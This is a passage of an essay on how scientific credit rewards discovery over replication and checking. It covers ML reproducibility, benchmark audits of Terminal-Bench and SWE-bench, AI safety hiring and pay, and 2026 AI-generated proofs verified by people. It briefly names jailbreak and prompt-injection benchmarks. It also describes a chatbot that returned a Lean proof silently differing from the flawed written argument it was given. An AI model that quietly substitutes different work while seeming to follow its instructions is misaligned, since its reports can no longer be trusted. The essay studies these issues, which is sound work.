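Later studies suggest that papers that fail to replicate are eventually cited less. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covers 228 such papers and estimates an average decline of 14%, growing over time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* covers 98 articles and estimates a decline of 5% to 9%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

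In that study, fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original paper also cited its replication. By comparison, scooped teams in structural biology got 44% of the combined citations to their paper and the one that beat it. The psychology figure is probably low partly because the replications were published together in one paper about the whole field, so readers of a particular study could easily miss that someone had repeated it.

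### Machine learning papers that others can reproduce

For machine learning, Raff used his own record of trying to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a success when he confirmed at least three-quarters of a paper's claims. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped, which suggests that many of the failures came from poor descriptions of sound results, though authors with sound results may also have been more willing to help. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a much lower estimate, 26%, which other researchers reached indirectly by examining 400 articles from two AI conferences.

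Raff then modeled how many citations a year each paper in his sample received. The model included whether he had reproduced the paper, along with features such as public code, the number of references per page and whether the paper appeared at a workshop. Papers he had reproduced collected citations faster, as did papers with public code.

He picked many of the papers because they interested him, so they don't represent the field. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) found very few studies of incentives for rigor in machine learning, so this one sample gets more weight than it should. The result also has more than one possible explanation. Other researchers may have tried the methods and dropped the ones that didn't work, which would mean the field does a lot of checking that is never published. Or clearly written papers may be easier both to reproduce and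 to build on.

The same doubt applies to code. Hicsonmez and his co-authors found that at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025, papers with public code averaged more than twice the citations of papers without it. Yet the share of papers with code fell at all five in 2025. If publishing code doubled an author's citations, ambitious authors would have a strong reason to share more of it. Perhaps strong teams both share code and write papers that people would cite anyway.

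Even if Raff is right that citations reward reproducible work, that credit goes to the original author and not to the person who confirms the result.

### What a critic earns

Kitcher expected that overturning a famous result would bring enough credit to attract people to do it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case that should have supported his argument. Distill, a respected online journal, published a critique of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original. Almost any paper looks small beside one so widely read, and 2% of its citations may be respectable for an ordinary paper, but that is far from enough to make a critic famous.

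Other corrections hardly reach readers. The paper behind Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results weren't reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. The big machine learning conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper or attach a correction, which is one reason Schaeffer's group wants a conference track for refutations. Hicsonmez and his co-authors cite a study that found that only 0.05% of AI papers are retracted, and that some retracted papers gained up to eight times as many citations after retraction as before.

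Researchers who only re-run other people's methods have even less new work to offer. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that re-implementations of existing methods rarely appear because new methods are much more likely to be published. They think papers showing that an established method fails are received somewhat better than papers whose own new method fails. Using a model in *Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications*, Ventura (2022) found that reducing the bias against negative results draws more researchers into replication.

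Reviewers' comments show why plain replications do badly. ICLR's 2025 review form required reviewers to assess novelty. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), which analyzed reviews of 182 papers, reports that reviewers compare contributions with earlier work and separate improvements in implementation from conceptual advances. In the 2026 reviews collected in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one reviewer praises a "completely new, critical, and timely research problem", and another marks a paper down as "primarily procedural integration of existing components". Even a careful replication offers neither a new problem nor a conceptual advance. Boudreau's experiment with research proposals suggested that reviewers may also resist very unfamiliar ideas, but replications do badly because they are too familiar.

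Hicsonmez and his co-authors report from their own experience that reviewers reject simple methods for "lack of technical novelty" even when those methods beat the best existing ones. Authors respond by making their methods more complicated, which makes them harder to reproduce.

### New benchmarks earn ordinary credit

People who build tests do much better. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models with 382 other papers on the same three topics. The topics were jailbreaks (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) and hallucination (plausible falsehoods). The 31 were all the benchmarks the team could find from the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

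Benchmark papers collected citations at about the same rate as papers on new attacks or defenses. The benchmarks' code got more stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to mark projects they like. So, as far as citations went, researchers had no reason to avoid building a new benchmark.

Chu's team took the comparison papers from curated lists that also included all the benchmarks, so both groups were already fairly visible. Many benchmarks never become that visible. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that researchers concentrated on a small number of datasets and that many others failed to find users. The average return on a new benchmark may therefore hide many failures, as the average for new methods does.

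Among the 31 benchmarks, those with more prominent authors tended to be cited more. The correlation between a benchmark's citation count and its best-known author's h-index (a measure based on how many well-cited papers someone has) was 0.73. Papers with code that ran had more citations than papers with no accessible code.

However, Chu's team found no significant link between citations and how often authors updated their code or how quickly they answered problem reports. Only 27 of the benchmarks had public code, so the study could easily have missed a modest reward for maintenance, though probably not a large one.

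As a result of this neglect, only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. The others often needed changes because their code required particular versions of other software. If two laboratories patch the code differently, they may run different tests under the same name. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found that 55 of 56 medical language-model benchmarks gave public access to their materials, but 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. According to *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), there is "no shared answer yet" to questions such as how often to re-run a benchmark, who maintains it and who pays for the computing.

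The priority rule partly explains why benchmarks are poorly maintained. Users cite whoever introduced a benchmark, so anyone who repairs it later adds to somebody else's citation count. But maintenance would probably suffer without the rule too, because every laboratory benefits from a working benchmark and would prefer that another laboratory maintain it. Volunteers who maintain free software face the same problem, although they are not racing to publish.

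### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how much upkeep even a careful test needs. It gives coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) 89 command-line tasks, and a program grades the results. Before release, its makers had people and language models review the tasks and look for ways to cheat. Within months, its public issue trackers held more than 50 defect reports.

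In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited all 89 tasks with the help of AI agents. One agent gathered evidence about each task from its files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. Another judged what was wrong, if anything, and drafted a repair. A third ran the known correct solution and challenged the verdict. Human maintainers made the final decisions. Their review was needed because the agents caught only 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers finally repaired, and raised 15 false alarms.

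In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions did not match what the grader checked. One task asked for a faster database query, but the grader also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. In 43%, something outside the test had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page. In 29%, the problem was in the computing environment, such as a memory limit that was too low. Some tasks had more than one defect.

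Buchanan's team then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. The overall ranking barely changed. An agent that scored 60% on the old version would typically score between 64% and 65% on the new one, but Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, gained over 10 points and climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Anyone who used the old scores to choose between closely ranked agents may have chosen the wrong one.

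The audit is verification work, and it did lead to a paper. But the paper also offers a reusable procedure, a new term ("benchmark maintenance debt", for the backlog of defects) and a new version of the test. Audits of SWE-bench, which asks AI systems to fix real software bugs, have taken much the same form:

- *UTBoost* (2025) introduced a way of generating extra checks. It exposed 169 wrong fixes that had passed in SWE-bench Verified, a version that professional developers had already vetted, and changed 11 of 45 rankings.
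- Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote deliberately wrong fixes to find gaps in the same test, and strengthened the checks on half of its 500 tasks. About one in five of the fixes that had passed then failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

Auditors earn credit by adding something new to the check, much as the scooped biologists did by putting "mechanism" in their titles. This works well when the audit needs a clever tool or turns up serious errors. If a team had re-checked all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and found them sound, users would have had just as good a reason to trust the scores, but the team would have had far less to publish. Citation counts also leave out the people who filed the original defect reports.

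### Papers that nobody writes

Nearly all of these figures describe finished, public papers, which makes replication and evaluation look better rewarded than they are. Suppose published replications and discoveries both average 20 citations, but journals accept one replication in five and one discovery in two. If rejected papers get no citations, a replicator can expect 4 citations per study and a discoverer 10. A comparison of published papers would show no difference. If journals accept only the most surprising replications, those might even average more citations than published discoveries.

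In machine learning, preprints reduce the harm of being rejected for lack of novelty, because the author can post the paper anyway and others can cite it. The author still loses the conference publication, which hiring committees notice but citation counts don't reflect.

Researchers could measure part of the loss using ICLR's public reviews, which include those of rejected papers. They could compare how often replications and new methods are accepted when reviewers judge them equally sound. But neither the reviews nor a literature search would include the researcher who reported the badly tuned optimizer comparison only on Twitter, or show that a student considered replicating a result before proposing a new method instead. Counting such people would require asking researchers how they choose their work or following their careers.

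## Where researchers go, and the reasons they give

Evidence on how researchers choose their work comes from employment records, job applications and interviews. Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, and most of the surveys are small.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, gives the most detailed public count. It estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from its estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.

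The author reached the technical figure by listing 67 active organizations and making an "intuitive guess" at the size of each from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The guesses are weakest for the large companies, where it is hard to say who counts as a safety researcher. The author estimated 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40, and the author conceded that the company figures could be too low. Under looser definitions of safety work, which can include policy and trust-and-safety staff, OpenAI alone has roughly 200 people.

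Another reader noticed that the author's latest revision had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the field might be 50% to 100% larger than the count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The author replied that the new list includes more organizations and uses a simpler model, which assumes that each organization has always been its present size. That assumption inflates the early numbers, so the field has probably grown faster than the 21% a year the author calculated.

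Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) gives a higher total of 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers, but the wiki's own fact check rated the claim only partly supported, because the underlying figure covers people working on all kinds of major AI risks. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

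AI research as a whole is far larger. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to U.S. Census Bureau employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. About 18,000 of them worked in industry between 2011 and 2021, or roughly 30 for every technical safety researcher in the world, before counting AI researchers at universities or in other countries. The comparison is crude, because the study counted anyone who had published mainly on AI, while the safety count covers only people who do safety work as a job. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences is much higher, at 8.3% in 2026 according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), because most people who write those safety papers have no visible tie to a safety organization.

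The forum post's list also gives a rough idea of how many people specialize in evaluation, though it has no category for replication. It puts three organizations in the evaluation category: the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 people), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). Together they account for a sixth of the technical total.

### Many applicants and empty posts

Employers in safety research should struggle to attract applicants if people avoid the field because it brings them too little credit, whereas many people should compete for each place if the field lacks jobs, mentors or money.

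The best figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round and 126 (5.7%) received offers. The program accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Other programs also turn away many applicants, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers organizations template rejection letters.

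The number of applications overstates interest, because people can apply to several programs and some have little chance of getting into any of them. The later stages of the MATS process are more informative. Mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 63 were waitlisted instead of receiving an offer. For its next round, MATS (2026) offered fellows $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, over ten weeks. On those terms, taking all 63 would have cost a little under $2 million, plus housing, meals and travel. That is a modest sum for a field with large philanthropic backers. Adding mentors would be harder, and the program already needs about 100 of them for about 120 fellows.

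MATS reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organizations. Less selective programs probably have lower rates. MATS mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so some applicants may see the fellowship mainly as a route to a well-paid company job. The application figures therefore show that many people want to enter safety research on the terms offered, but not that they would do so for the work alone.

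Yet some employers leave posts empty rather than risk a bad hire. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead or recruit for its organizations. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round immediately looked qualified. Some posts still stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so people with frustrating experiences are probably overrepresented. Many of the professionals also wanted jobs in operations or policy, not research.

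The two findings are consistent if the shortage is of experienced people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who wanted to join, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly concluded that employers most want people who can lead work on their own. MATS and BlueDot both train newcomers, so neither is a neutral judge of what the field needs.

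*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 heads of organizations, who found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. None of these is a kind of researcher whom the prospect of more citations would obviously attract.

The priority rule could still help explain why senior researchers are scarce. A researcher's reputation is partly tied to a subject. Someone who has spent ten years earning credit for faster training methods gives up much of it by moving to the study of deceptive models, while a new graduate has little reputation to lose. That would produce the pattern employers describe, with many junior researchers and few senior ones.

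But a field that doubled in size between 2022 and 2025 would have few experienced people anyway. Even if nobody had left, half of its staff would have less than three years in the field, and normal turnover would raise that share. A study could separate the two explanations by following established AI researchers and checking whether those whose old citations remain useful in safety, such as specialists in adversarial examples, move into it more readily than others. Until then, junior researchers provide better evidence, because they most need credit to get a first permanent job and should be the first to stay away if safety work brought too little of it.

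The way these organizations hire also makes being first matter less. The people MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague they knew, more than credentials or even publications. That makes it harder for outsiders to get in, but it also lets researchers build careers there without often being first to publish.

### What researchers say about their choices

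In one series of surveys, the share of machine learning researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in a later round. But respondents could want this without giving up anything themselves, and we can't tell from their answers what would make them do safety research.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked AI safety and ethics researchers a narrower question: what stops them from running studies with human participants? The survey was meant to explain why researchers test for harm to people mostly with benchmarks and simulated users. Most of the 93 respondents came through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and others through social media and searches for people who had written influential papers, so the survey has no meaningful response rate. Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from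 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Publications and careers came near the bottom of the table, which at face value is evidence against the idea that the priority rule draws researchers away. But a lack of time is hard to separate from a concern for credit. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a benchmark gives a good result in a few months and "then it's done". The slowness of those studies would matter less to that colleague if nobody counted papers or raced to publish them. People may also find it easier to say they lack time than to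 admit they worry about their careers.

Funding constraints are easier to interpret. The same interviewee estimated that a computational study costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Full journal credit for second-place findings would not have saved that experiment.

Among the 17 people whom Bo and colleagues interviewed, some named their supervisors as the obstacle. A doctoral student whose adviser "just wants to improve on the benchmarks and achieve AGI" planned to fit in the work the student thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A norm about credit can affect students this way even if they don't care about credit themselves, because a supervisor who has built a career on capability results may regard them as the safe choice for students. In this case, though, the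 supervisor may simply have wanted to build more capable systems. Neither the priority rule nor pay would explain why another student avoided human studies for fear that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss them as "woman" research.

Pressure to beat the best existing score depends on the field. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), computer scientists described how they use language model leaderboards. All three researchers in natural language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the strongest current models, while researchers in human-computer interaction and computer systems reported no such pressure. One of the natural language processing researchers looked for gaps the leaderboards left, because "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well". This matches what Kitcher's model predicts, but the sample is tiny.

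Researchers in computing mention credit more often when they discuss replication. In *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026), more than half of the participants who wrote comments mentioned reviewers' preference for novelty, and some said it was one reason their community does so few replications. One participant complained of "too much of a premium on 'novelty'" throughout computer science. Others blamed confusion about what counts as a replication, or a lack of interest.

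*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) reports why 25 researchers who study how people use security tools would replicate a study. Nineteen mentioned convenience, such as having the original materials, or an expectation that the results had changed. Only five mentioned personal conviction. A changed result is a new finding, so replication gave some of these researchers a way to be first. Eight of the 25 thought researchers should replicate every study, which would take more time than anyone has.

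Novelty also matters to some safety and evaluation work. Researchers who apply AI to social problems said in interviews for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) that conferences seldom count the engineering needed to put a system into use as a contribution. One had presented field work as an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances. Benchmark maintainers face much the same problem. In *AI Research Is Not Magic, It Has to Be Reproducible and Responsible* (Hrckova, Renoux and colleagues, 2026), AI doctoral students reported several practical obstacles to reproducible work. The study's researchers recommended better tools for tracking versions of data and code, and reproducibility initiatives at conferences and journals.

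AI may now be adding to researchers' fear of being scooped. One respondent to *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) called it risky to work on publicly known conjectures that an AI system might solve first.

### The pull of pay

Moves from universities to companies are better evidence about pay than surveys, because they show what people chose when real money was involved. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers Akcigit and colleagues followed worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, against $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. Over the same two decades, average earnings of AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, partly because the category came to include more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

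The economists compared people who left academia for industry with people of the same age and field who moved from one academic job to another in the same period. Using academics who had also moved made the comparison fairer, since people who change jobs for any reason tend to get a raise. Three years after the move, those in industry earned 63% more than the comparison group. They also published about 65% fewer papers a year and received several times as many patents.

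Researchers who cared only about recognition from their peers would be unlikely to give up publishing for higher pay. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites evidence that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for roughly 20% less, the same discount that biology postdocs seemed to accept for more scientific freedom. Suppose an academic earning $100,000 values publishing at the same rate. A $163,000 job with no publishing would be worth about $130,000 to that person, still $30,000 more than the academic job. Job security, teaching and freedom to choose a topic also affect real choices, but together they would have to be worth more than that $30,000 to keep the person in academia.

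Citations help researchers get these offers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. As Sanders and Schneier report the result, researchers about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in career stage as well as citations, so the ratio overstates the effect of citations alone.

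Still, credit and pay are connected. A student who wants only an industry salary has good reason to write widely cited papers first. Without the priority rule, companies would still look for talented young people and outbid universities for them, but they would have to identify them differently, perhaps from code or a trial project.

High pay at AI companies doesn't by itself draw people from safety into capability research, because the same companies also hire safety researchers. It more directly moves people out of universities, where they could publish without an employer's permission. Independent checking suffers most, because a researcher who joins a company can keep studying safety but can't easily publish an audit of that company's claims.

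### Computing power and access to models

Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe a decisive shift of AI research from universities to private laboratories with better access to data, computing power and engineers. In *Building the AI-Forward Research University*, Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the largest academic computing project in American history, at $457 million over ten years, with a few weeks of spending by one large cloud company. This comparison seems to understate the gap, since Sanders and Schneier expect four technology firms to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, or about $445 million per firm per day.

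In an older survey by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, respondents named talent more often than computing power as the limit on which projects they took up. About 35% of academics in that survey ranked better computing resources as a reason to move to the private sector, according to *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Models have grown much larger since then, so these answers may be out of date. More recently, a researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* complained that reviewers asked why the experiments hadn't used larger models, which no academic budget could pay for.

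A shortage of computing power affects the three kinds of work differently. It probably pushes university researchers toward safety and building new tests, since they can study the internals of a small model, attack a public one or write a benchmark without training anything large. This may partly explain why so many safety papers come from people with no safety funding.

The effect is much worse for replication. Suppose a company spends $10 million training a model with a new method and reports that the method works better than the old one. An independent team checking the comparison has to train two models, one with each method, and might spend twice as much. Few universities could afford that even if the confirmation earned as much credit as the original paper. Smaller versions are cheaper, but a method that fails at small scale may work at large scale, so a failure wouldn't show that the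 original finding was wrong.

People interviewed by MATS distinguished research into new safety methods from building those methods into a product, where making a model refuse harmful requests must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't study this product work, however much funding they have, because it depends on the company's own systems, and companies fill those jobs largely from their existing engineers. The number of people doing this work depends on how many the companies assign to it, whatever other researchers think of the results.

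### Commercial races and priority races

AI companies also race to be first, but they compete for customers and investment. The race between scientists rewards only teams that publish, whereas publishing a method can help a company's rivals catch up. A company that comes second can still win the market with a cheaper or better product.

A company with a good result would therefore act in opposite ways in the two races. If companies mainly wanted scientific priority, they would publish quickly. According to Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, the leading companies have been publishing less research, and the investor Andy Konwinski is trying to persuade academics to publish more in response. The employment records fit this pattern, since industry's share of American AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, while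 its share of AI papers rose by only about five.

The races also do different damage. A priority race gives researchers little reward for confirming someone else's findings. A commercial race makes delay expensive, which threatens any work that holds up a model's release, including safety tests that would be new to science. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at AI companies probably give too much weight to short-term revenue growth and too little to long-term safety. The argument is based on incentives and press reports, not measurements, and companies also have commercial reasons to test, since they can lose customers if a model behaves badly in public.

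The commercial race may encourage replication inside companies. Before a company spends heavily on training a model with a new method, it has a strong reason to rerun the experiment that supported the method, because it would pay for any mistake itself. An academic who builds a paper on a false result may never find out. If companies do a lot of this checking, replication is less scarce than it appears to outsiders, but the results stay private and other researchers repeat the same failures.

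Ending the priority rule would change little of this. A company would still have the same reasons to release quickly and to keep useful methods from its rivals. It might even publish less. Companies let their researchers publish partly because researchers will accept lower pay in return, largely for the recognition that new findings bring. If that recognition disappeared, permission to publish would be worth less to researchers, and a company would save less on pay by granting it. Reforms that add credit for confirming results without reducing credit for discovery would avoid that problem.

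## Cases where AI systems find results first and people check them

The priority rule rewards new results, which have always been hard to produce. During 2026, AI systems made them much easier to find in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These fields have little to do with AI safety, but they show most clearly who gets the credit when an AI system can find a result first and much of the human work is checking it.

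### Two proofs in one day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP differs from VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. The conjecture concerns two sums formed from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds up certain products of the entries with alternating plus and minus signs, and it can be computed quickly. The permanent adds up the same products with plus signs only. Both companies proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the field's most important result of the year so far.

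The releases came 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Anthropic's result was also slightly stronger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic showed the number of steps grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for an n × n table and some constant c, while OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

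Anthropic's paper lists only Claude and the company as authors. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Fortnow's post the next day discusses only Anthropic's proof, as a strict priority rule would suggest. Aaronson and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* mention that Anthropic was first but credit both companies. Citations cannot yet show how other researchers will divide the credit, though scooped biologists who finished within a month of the winner lost nothing.

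Companies don't get tenure for discoveries, so Anthropic and OpenAI presumably want credit because it improves their reputation with customers, investors and recruits. Although they compete commercially, in this case they published at once, as scientists do, probably because a theorem about permanents does little to help a rival build a better product. Anthropic's being first did little for everyone else, because without it the world would have had a proof less than four hours later, unless OpenAI hurried its release in response.

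People still compete with AI companies for credit, and sometimes they dispute it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one case in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. On September 8, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working toward the same result for about a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The day before the announcement, they had posted proofs for two related systems of equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Whoever is right, discussing a promising idea is much riskier when a rival can finish the work in 88 hours.

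### Credit for checking an algorithm

On the day of the two proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades, and one of them, Aaronson's wife, had spent about two years on the problem. Khanna and his co-authors credit the main ideas to the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and describe their own part as verifying the argument and then simplifying and clarifying it.

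Three people got authorship credit for a major result by doing verification work, because nobody had published the result before. If another team checks the same proof next month, it will get only the credit replicators usually get. The priority rule still applies, but it rewards the first person to publish a checked version. That gives researchers a reason to check new AI results quickly but little reason to check them again. If several teams have the same model output, they may rush the checking to get the credit.

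New results may also earn less credit as they become common. In November Yupan Liu posted a proof, written with AI help, that quantum interactive proofs with two messages are as powerful as those with more. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the result would have been one of the top complexity results of 2025, but that days after it appeared he had to remind himself it had happened.

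In the earlier example of sixty researchers, such a fall in credit moves people into checking without any reform. If the credit for discovery halves from 100 units to 50 while checking still earns 20, the number of checkers rises from 10 to 17. But when machines make discovery easier, the number of checkers the field needs also changes. Suppose the value of human discovery drops from 100 to 25, and a large number of unchecked results raises the value of checking from 50 to 75. The best split then has 45 checkers, so the shortage is worse than before even though more people are checking.

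### Young mathematicians' prospects

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, the kind of people who might do this checking. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released 712 papers at once, so the figure may understate how worried they became later. But worried people may have been more likely to respond, and the survey measured their expectations rather than what happened to their careers.

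These mathematicians had lost some of the credit they expected to earn, though none for their past work, because a young mathematician traditionally gets a first job by solving a problem that others have failed to solve. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that a theorem's difficulty used to determine, more or less, how much it mattered. Now that machines can produce many hard proofs, mathematicians have to decide openly what they value. He thinks they learned to make these judgments through years of doing mathematics. If he is right, a field that stops hiring people for proving theorems will eventually lose the people who can judge which theorems matter.

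People also like being first for reasons other than credit. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the postdoc Arpan Sadhukhan writes that he enjoys finding an idea even if it is already known, but is happier when it seems new. Giving more credit for checking wouldn't replace the pleasure of finding something new.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

The two VP proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Lean removes what used to be the slowest part of checking mathematics, when experts spent months looking for a gap in the argument. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. Anthropic's Lean proof that VP differs from VNP is about 73,000 lines long, but nobody needs to read them to know that the formal theorem is true.

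Somebody still has to read the formal statement. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lean confirms the theorem somebody typed in, which may not be the one they meant. For VP and VNP, a reader has to compare the formal definitions of a circuit, the permanent and polynomial size with Valiant's, which takes real work but much less than checking the whole proof.

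Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show that the written paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was wrong.

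Bastounis and his co-authors found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean version in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, whereas the Lean version needs five, so the written claim is stronger than the one the computer checked. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn the method or reuse that estimate.

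Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result matters. The official Navier–Stokes problem has several versions, and OpenAI settled those in which an outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain that most people have in mind the versions without such a force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said it would take its time deciding what had been achieved and who should get the credit.

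People also have to understand the proofs, and AI can already help with that. Readers complained that the papers OpenAI released in October were badly written, and Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, reports that Claude writes them up better. Simplifying and clarifying proofs, which earned Khanna's team part of its credit, may therefore become easy too.

### Experiments have no proof checker

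AI safety, evaluation and replication depend mostly on experiments. If a team claims that a new training method makes a model less deceptive, a computer can rerun the code and confirm the score, but it can't certify that the test measures deception, that the comparison model was a fair choice, or that the effect would appear in a larger model.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, express the difference as an effective cost of verification,

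C = c / κ,

where c is the labor that a check takes and κ, between 0 and 1, is how decisively the check settles the question. Suppose a long proof takes experts 1,000 hours to check but the check settles the matter, so κ is 1 and the effective cost is 1,000 hours. A behavioral experiment that takes only 300 hours to repeat, with κ at 0.2, costs 1,500. Lean cuts c for proofs to almost nothing. Faster reruns would cut c for experiments too, but κ would stay low.

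Open-data badges don't replace checking. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) cites a study of a journal issue whose articles carried these badges. Researchers who reran the analyses could fully reproduce only one article in fourteen.

### The argument that checking is now the scarce task

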